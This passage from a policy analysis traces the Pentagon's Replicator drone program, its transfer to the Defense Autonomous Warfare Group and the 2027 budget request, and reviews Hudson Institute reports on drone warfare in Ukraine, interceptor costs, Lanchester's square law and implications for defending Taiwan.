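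### Clark and Patt interview the Defense Innovation Unit

On 12 December 2024, Clark and Patt questioned Aditi Kumar, DIU's deputy director, at Hudson. Their invitation, Hudson Institute's *Accelerating Replicator and Fielding Technologies for Today's Fight* (2024), was much more favorable to Replicator than Clark's testimony. It credited the initiative with using American strengths in innovation and adaptability and with "directly tackling" the problems of commanders in the field, as Clark had said in 2023 the Pentagon should.

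Kumar told them Replicator was "in good shape". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*, she expected it to deliver thousands of drones in several domains on time, within eight months. She also said DIU had learned to start early on the hardest problems, which were often in software. The big challenges were getting autonomous systems to work together and linking the services' command systems, so that one service's drone could direct another's. This supports Clark's view that integration would be harder than production.

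Kumar also said Ukraine's experience showed that drone software needs an update every three or four weeks, far more often than the Pentagon was used to paying for. She thought frequent updates would also make the services less afraid of committing to a drone that might soon be obsolete. The Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Official Discusses Progress on Replicator* repeats her assurance about the schedule, and neither account reports that Clark or Patt challenged it.

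### How many drones arrived

Kumar's forecast looked doubtful six months later. Hicks and Sherman quote a former military official at DIU who said that when he left in June 2025, Replicator had delivered "hundreds" of systems and had thousands more on contract. To reach even 2,000 by the end of August, the Pentagon would have had to field more drones in the last two or three months than in the first 22. That was possible because deliveries were continuing, but in June 2026 Hicks and Sherman still could not say whether the program had met its goal.

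On this evidence, Clark's prediction that industry could not deliver thousands of useful drones in two years was closer to the truth than Kumar's. If anything, Clark was too optimistic about industry, since he had in mind aircraft more like Turkey's TB2, and Replicator was behind even though some of its drones were much smaller. His explanation, a lack of orders, is less certain. By June 2025 the orders existed, but the late budgets had held up funding, and the public record does not show how much of the delay came from Congress and how much from the factories.

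The same count weakens Pompeo and Clark's claim that the Pentagon could field a hedge force within a year. Fifteen months after they made it, the program they wanted to expand had delivered hundreds of systems for the entire military. Replicator did not have the budget they proposed, but more money would not have removed the need to build factories and train operators.

Hicks and Sherman would also judge the program by other standards. They describe the drones as a way to push the Pentagon to act, and deny that Hicks thought numbers alone would defeat the PLA. They argue that the core of Replicator survived a change of president and party. Paparo, its main customer, said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive" and that his forces were using it in exercises. Hegseth told Congress that it had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands of systems. Hicks and Sherman estimate, from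 their own reading of the July 2025 budget law, that Congress put $4 billion to $8 billion into more systems of the kinds Replicator 1 had bought.

This account comes from the people who designed the program, who lost access to its internal figures when they left office in January 2025. They admit some mistakes, such as waiting too long to disclose the cost. They offer good evidence that the Pentagon continued to want cheap drones, but the war in Ukraine would probably have sustained that demand without Replicator. They have a stronger case for crediting Replicator with the three-month selection process, which was within Hicks's control and much faster than usual.

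### From Replicator to DAWG

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator 1 to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion piece, describes Replicator by then as "limping along", with lawmakers complaining of stalled progress and no permanent home or steady funding. Hicks had chosen part of that weakness when she promised that Replicator would not be a program of record, which let her start quickly but left the effort without its own place in the budget once she was gone.

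DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, which put the request at $53.6 billion, that the money covered "all unmanned efforts", including training and sustainment, and brought them under common oversight for the first time. The comparison therefore exaggerates the growth, since some of the increase comes from grouping existing work under one heading.

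Less than a third of the $53.6 billion request would buy drones. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks it down as follows.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defending against them | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

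Collaborative autonomy, the software that Kumar had called a big challenge, would get $4.5 billion, more than four times the planned cost of Replicator 1. Clark would presumably approve, although this is little more than a quarter of the sum for buying the drones.

The Pentagon also started Drone Dominance, a $1 billion effort to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. If Replicator's "multiple thousands" meant 4,000, its $1 billion came to $250,000 each, so the two programs were buying very different machines. Drones at the lower price suit ground troops better than a war across the Pacific. For longer ranges, the Pentagon signed contracts in 2026 for cruise missiles that cost less than $500,000 and fly 500 miles. Three of the suppliers, Anduril, Leidos and Zone 5, had worked on the Enterprise Test Vehicle.

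Patt asked about this new approach in June 2026, when he interviewed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, for Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). Michael explained that companies compete in stages, with more money for those that advance and more American parts required at each stage. Patt observed that the Pentagon was using demand to build a domestic supply chain. Clark's 2023 recommendations to Congress did not include such a commitment.

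Michael also said that he was "essentially starting from scratch" on uncrewed systems because the previous administration had no sophisticated drone program. Patt disputed a similar remark about artificial intelligence, saying he had read the earlier strategies himself, but he did not challenge the one about drones or ask what had become of Replicator's thousands of drones. He questioned Michael more closely about a new Pentagon office for "mission engineering and integration", which takes urgent problems from the Joint Staff and looks for combinations of systems to solve them. The office's work closely resembles the mission integration that Patt and Clark had proposed. When Patt asked whether the services would resist it, Michael said he expected them to, and that it made no sense for four services to buy essentially the same drone in four versions. He wanted a standard body that each service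 could customize. This would lower costs but could also reduce the variety that Clark had counted on to confuse Chinese planners.

At an Army conference in October 2026, Hegseth called for still more, about $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. He called it a one-time investment that would take the military from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions. Oliverio treats the sum as separate from the 2027 request, but the two may overlap, because Michael had said in June that a large part of the money for autonomous systems depended on reconciliation. If Congress refused, Michael said, the Pentagon would buy fewer of these systems and might have to give up some expensive weapons to pay for cheap ones. Gallagher had wanted to avoid the same tradeoff, then on a far smaller scale.

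Congress had shown some caution about whether industry could keep up. In the 2026 defense authorization act, it told the Pentagon to set up a working group on the capacity of American small-drone makers, according to a statement at a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) where DAWG's director testified. Hegseth was still trying to win the reconciliation money when he spoke two weeks into fiscal 2027.

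The Pentagon is now planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. The command would group forces by the type of machine they use, whereas Clark and Patt wanted to group them by the war they might have to fight.

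## 2025 and 2026: what Hudson's analysts learned from the drone war in Ukraine

Hudson's analysts published three reports on the drone war in Ukraine between November 2025 and mid-2026, while the Pentagon was moving Replicator into DAWG. The analysts agree that a drone has to keep changing to stay useful, but disagree about how far drones have changed the war and how much quantity matters.

### Fried's limited revolution

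In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (November 2025), Fried described drones as a tactical revolution that had not become a strategic one. Small drones let both armies watch a zone 10 to 20 kilometers deep, and in many sectors tanks had stopped maneuvering because drones would find and destroy them almost at once. A drone team could hit supply points 50 kilometers behind the front. Yet drones had not given either army a breakthrough. Both still had to hold ground and find soldiers, and each side countered the other's new drones within weeks. Fried contrasted this with blitzkrieg, which reshaped whole campaigns, and with nuclear weapons, which changed the logic of war itself.

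The distinction works better on land than at sea. By Fried's count, Russia had lost about 20 vessels to a country with no conventional navy, and had given up the western Black Sea. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine’s Drone War*, notes that grain brought in 41 percent of Ukraine's trade revenue in 2021 and that most of the grain left through ports around Odesa. Protecting that trade was more than a tactical success. On land, Fried's judgment has held up so far. One month of small Russian losses is not a breakthrough, although April 2026 was the first month since Ukraine's 2024 incursion into Kursk in which Russia lost more territory than it gained, according to Institute for the Study of War assessments cited in The Bulwark's *Ukraine’s Secret Weapon*.

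Fried wanted Western armies to stop treating drones as accessories and build them into how units maneuver. That would take faster experiments, large factories, and designs that can change during production. France had burdened its drone programs with too many specifications and fallen almost 15 years behind in combat drones before committing €5 billion to catch up. Fried wrote that adaptability matters more than "sheer numbers", but warned that Russia's factory output could overwhelm Ukraine's drones, which are often better.

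### Learning faster than the enemy

In March 2026, *The Quick and the Dead*, by Clark, Crone and Patt, presented a general theory of military advantage based on adaptability. It argues that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better weapons. In the method they call Adaptation in Contact, fighting and intelligence collection produce data, engineers use the data to change software, tactics or equipment, and the changes reach the troops before the enemy can respond. They compare this with nineteenth-century railroads and telegraphs, which every major power had but only Prussia organized well enough to exploit in war.

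Their main modern example is Ukraine's drone boats, whose builders changed hulls, payloads and software after studying data from each attack. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) described one adaptation in The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*. Russia began hunting the boats with aircraft and helicopters, so Ukraine put air-to-air missiles on a new version and shot down at least one helicopter.

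The word "decisively" is harder to defend. In April 2026 Clark said on the podcast From the Crow's Nest, in *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, that Ukraine was in a stalemate partly because the Russians had learned to adapt too. He added that the spread of technology makes decisive results hard to achieve. Faster adaptation could still win a war if one side stayed ahead for long enough, but neither side has done so on land in Ukraine. Pettyjohn had found the same pattern in CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). Ukraine pioneered attacks with first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, and Russia soon copied them.

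Clark and colleagues blame three divisions for slowing the Pentagon down. Those who fight are too far from those who buy equipment, intelligence agencies are too far from military operations, and budgets depend on predictions instead of current needs. They propose "digital rails", which would carry battlefield data to engineers, test changes in simulation and send updates to units within hours. Clark acknowledged on the podcast that an enemy would see the commercial data centers behind such a system as targets. According to Kasapoğlu, Iranian Shahed drones had already struck two Amazon cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, disrupting financial systems across the region.

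In his 2023 testimony, Clark had said that Ukraine's goal in fielding drones was adaptability "rather than mass". In *Adapting to Win*, Clark and Patt later named "relevant capacity" as another lesson of Ukraine, meaning that a force needs enough of a new weapon to use, lose and modify.

### Kasapoğlu's case for cheap mass

Kasapoğlu concluded in mid-2026 that "inexpensive, updateable, and attritable mass under human command" will last. He sees Ukraine moving toward hyperwar, in which software and artificial intelligence link sensors to weapons so quickly that an enemy cannot keep up. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, think a quick decision in one battle matters less than the ability to change the whole force before the next.

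Drones have let Ukraine hold its front with very few soldiers. Kasapoğlu calculates that 64 to 96 soldiers per mile can occupy the forward positions, with more troops and drones behind them. Germany had about 3,500 per mile on the Western Front in 1915. In April 2026 Ukrainian units reportedly captured a Russian position using only aerial drones and ground robots. Half a year earlier, Fried had thought armed ground robots had only a marginal effect.

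Estimates of how much damage drones do are high but not quite comparable. Kasapoğlu attributes 70 to 80 percent of personnel casualties in 2025 to drones, Fried attributes up to 75 percent of combat losses to them, and KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) credits them with 80 to 85 percent of frontline targets engaged. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* cautions that many such figures come from drone units, which are competing for resources. The trend is still clear enough to show that CNAS's 2024 finding, that drones mattered more for surveillance than for strikes, is out of date.

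Kasapoğlu still advises NATO not to buy drones at the expense of artillery and other traditional firepower. He wants its members to connect their sensors and weapons, strengthen their drone defenses and adopt open designs whose parts they can replace quickly. He also wants them to train their software on the combat data that Ukraine agreed to share in early 2026.

### The price of stopping a Shahed

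Kasapoğlu puts the price of a Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000. Western interceptors cost from about $450,000 for an IRIS-T to $3.7 million for the most advanced Patriot missile. An interceptor therefore costs 15 ($450,000 ÷ $30,000) to 185 ($3.7 million ÷ $20,000) times as much as a Shahed.

In May 2026 Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities, about twice as many as in May 2025. Firing one IRIS-T missile at each of 8,000 targets would cost $3.6 billion. Those 8,000 would have cost Russia $240 million even if all of them had been real drones at the top price.

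But the ratio doesn't include the value of what the drone would have destroyed, or the cost of the drones that are stopped. If a $450,000 missile saves a $5 million transformer (an assumed price), the defender has made a good trade. Fried estimates that defenders stop 70 to 90 percent of long-range attack drones, so the attacker spends between $67,000 and $300,000 for each one that gets through. That is still cheap for a weapon that flies hundreds of kilometers, although its warhead is small and does little damage to hardened targets.

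Ukraine has also found a cheaper way to stop Shaheds. In March 2026 it made about 70 percent of its interceptions with its own interceptor drones, according to Kasapoğlu, who doesn't give their price. At an assumed $3,000 each, they would cost a tenth to a seventh of what Russia paid for the Shahed. But if IRIS-T missiles made the other 30 percent, the average interception would still cost about $137,000, or roughly five to seven times the price of a Shahed. A country that runs out of missiles also can't quickly buy more, whatever the cost ratio.

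NATO has fewer cheap options against drones. When Russian Gerbera drones entered Poland in September 2025, the allies sent F-16 and F-35 fighters, supported by a tanker, a radar aircraft and Patriot batteries. Kasapoğlu says a Gerbera costs no more than $10,000, which is less than it costs to fly an F-35 for an hour.

### What numbers are worth

The price of a drone matters partly because it determines how many each side can have. Military planners have long estimated the value of numbers with equations that Frederick Lanchester developed in 1916. In his square law, every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Let A and B be the sizes of two forces, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one unit of each destroys enemy units. Then:

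dA/dt = −*b*B and dB/dt = −*a*A

*a*A² − *b*B² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, so force A wins if *a*A² is larger than *b*B² at the start. Suppose 200 simple drones fight 100 drones that are each four times as effective. Both forces have a strength of 40,000 (1 × 200² and 4 × 100²), so having twice as many drones offsets a fourfold disadvantage in quality. If the drones were equally good, the larger force would destroy the smaller one and have about 173 left.

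This is the best mathematical argument for fielding drones by the thousand. Kasapoğlu thinks such formulas fail in Ukraine because they assume uniform forces, continuous fighting and fixed effectiveness, and take little account of terrain or human behavior. A drone's value there depends on its pilot, its software and the jamming it meets that week. If a new jammer cut the effectiveness of the 200 drones to a quarter, they would lose their whole advantage over 100 drones that had been equally good before the jamming. Kasapoğlu prefers the approach of Andrew Ilachinski, who argued in a 1996 study for the Center for Naval Analyses that war is a contest among many semi-independent units that keep adjusting to one another.

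The square law also fits one-way drones poorly, because they destroy themselves when they attack and so behave more like ammunition than troops. Kasapoğlu's objections count against using the law to forecast a battle, but they don't show that numbers are unimportant, and he offers no replacement formula.

The law also helps explain the claim that Clark and colleagues make for adaptation. An army with half as many drones as its enemy, all of equal quality at first, would need its drones to become four times as effective as the enemy's to offset the difference in numbers. If they improved by 15 percent a month relative to the enemy's, they would reach that level in about ten months, provided the army survived that long and the enemy kept learning more slowly.

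### Pilots, software and Chinese parts

People still steer or supervise most of the drones in Ukraine. Fried wrote that claims of full autonomy for Russia's Lancet-3 and Ukraine's Saker Scout were exaggerated, and Kasapoğlu reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Artificial intelligence helps with navigation, recognizes or locks onto targets, and guides some drones through the last part of an attack, when jamming is most likely to cut the pilot's link. Kasapoğlu describes one Russian drone, the V2U, as an exception that appears to choose its own targets.

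The supply of trained pilots limits how many drones a force can fly at once. Fried says that training a pilot takes three to four weeks and that many drones need their own pilot. The Ukrainian company Swarmer is developing software to coordinate large numbers of drones, but most NATO systems still use one operator for each machine.

Software also goes out of date quickly. Kumar, DIU's deputy director, had said that it was updated every three or four weeks, and Fried says every four to six, although a drone's airframe may hardly change. A drone that spent a year in a warehouse would miss at least eight updates. Hardware can go out of date even faster. Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that one Ukrainian unit ordered its drones no more than a week before a mission so that the makers could configure them for the current threat. The Pentagon therefore can't stockpile thousands of drones and expect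 them to work when a war begins.

In Ukraine, seven companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Fried reports that deliveries to the troops rose from 20,000 a month in 2024 to 200,000 a month in 2025. At the 2025 rate, Ukraine's troops would receive 340,000 drones, the total for the Pentagon's two-year Drone Dominance program, in less than two months. That rate comes to 2.4 million drones a year, but estimates of what Ukraine could build are higher, ranging from more than 4 million a year in Fried's memo to 10 million in KSE Institute's report, which came out the same month. Limited procurement funding may explain part of the gap, since Kasapoğlu says it is holding the industry back.

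Russia has moved further toward factory production, while much of Ukraine's industry still consists of startups. Russia has also organized its drone forces better. Rubicon, an elite Russian unit that develops tactics and spreads them to the rest of the army, grew from about 1,450 people in 2025 to roughly 5,000 by spring 2026.

Nearly all of Ukraine's drones contain Chinese parts or materials. Kasapoğlu writes that China controls 80 to 90 percent of the world drone market, makes 90 percent of the strong magnets used in motors, and processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium. Drones built with American or European parts cost much more. The low prices that make Ukraine's methods attractive therefore depend partly on Chinese suppliers, which the United States could not use in a war over Taiwan.

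### The Hedgehog exercise

Kasapoğlu's most striking evidence that NATO is unprepared comes from Hedgehog 2025, an exercise in Estonia in May 2025. More than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries took part, along with Ukrainian drone specialists, some of them straight from the front. In one scenario, a mechanized force of several thousand, including parts of a British brigade and an Estonian division, tried to attack across a battlefield full of drones. The Ukrainians used Delta, their battlefield-management system, to combine intelligence, identify targets and coordinate strikes. In about half a day, a team of around ten notionally destroyed 17 armored vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes.

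The numbers come from participants' accounts, not an official evaluation. Kasapoğlu doesn't say how many attacks failed, how umpires decided what counted as a hit, or what jammers and other defenses the attackers had. The result is good evidence that the allied troops did not hide or disperse well enough, but much weaker evidence of how many vehicles they would have lost in battle or how they would do after a few weeks of practice.

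### From the Black Sea to the Pacific

Ukraine's victory at sea looks like the best precedent for defending Taiwan, but geography helped Ukraine win. The Black Sea is only about 630 nautical miles across, and Kasapoğlu calculates that a drone boat can travel from Odesa to Sevastopol in less than 12 hours at 15 knots. Guam is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan, a trip of more than four days at the same speed. That distance is nearly three times the range of the Sea Baby boats that Ukraine used against the Kerch Bridge in 2023.

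In CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell likewise found that smaller drones have a time-distance problem in a war over Taiwan. Drones already on the island would not have this problem. CNAS analysts imagined such a defense in War on the Rocks' *Hellscape Taiwan* (2026), with underwater drones, cheap attack drones and anti-ship missiles hitting an invasion fleet 80 kilometers from the coast. Taiwan wants to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 drone boats, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. The precedent therefore supports arming Taiwan, or storing American drones there, more than sending small drones from distant bases.

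Ukraine's boats also relied on satellite links such as Starlink, which let people ashore steer them to the target. China would try hard to break those links, so drones in the Pacific may need more autonomy than Ukraine has tested.

On land, Ukraine turned to drones partly because it was short of soldiers, artillery and aircraft. Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that small drones work at ranges of 10 to 20 kilometers and that FPV drones usually carry less than five kilograms of explosive. That is enough to stop a vehicle but not a troopship. They would matter if Chinese troops got ashore. In *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics*, Bailey and Kagan (2024) point out that a successful invasion ends in ground combat, where some of Ukraine's lessons apply directly and others need major changes. Making up for the American missile shortage that worried Clark in 2023 would require larger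 drones.

Lack of time may be the biggest obstacle for Clark and his colleagues. Ukraine made its first publicly reported drone-boat attack eight months after Russia invaded, and then had years to improve. A Chinese fleet could reach Taiwan long before engineers finished a four-week software update. Clark answered on From the Crow's Nest that a war over Taiwan could become a long one, and that American forces can start learning now from China's aggressive acts short of war. They could also use feints to keep Chinese planners uncertain, as he had long advised. American forces would learn something about Chinese radars and jammers from such encounters, but much less about how China would defend an invasion fleet under fire.

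CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025) concludes that China's military is learning from both sides of the war in Ukraine and developing autonomous swarms for an invasion or blockade of Taiwan. China could build these swarms with parts from the same suppliers that Ukraine's drones depend on.
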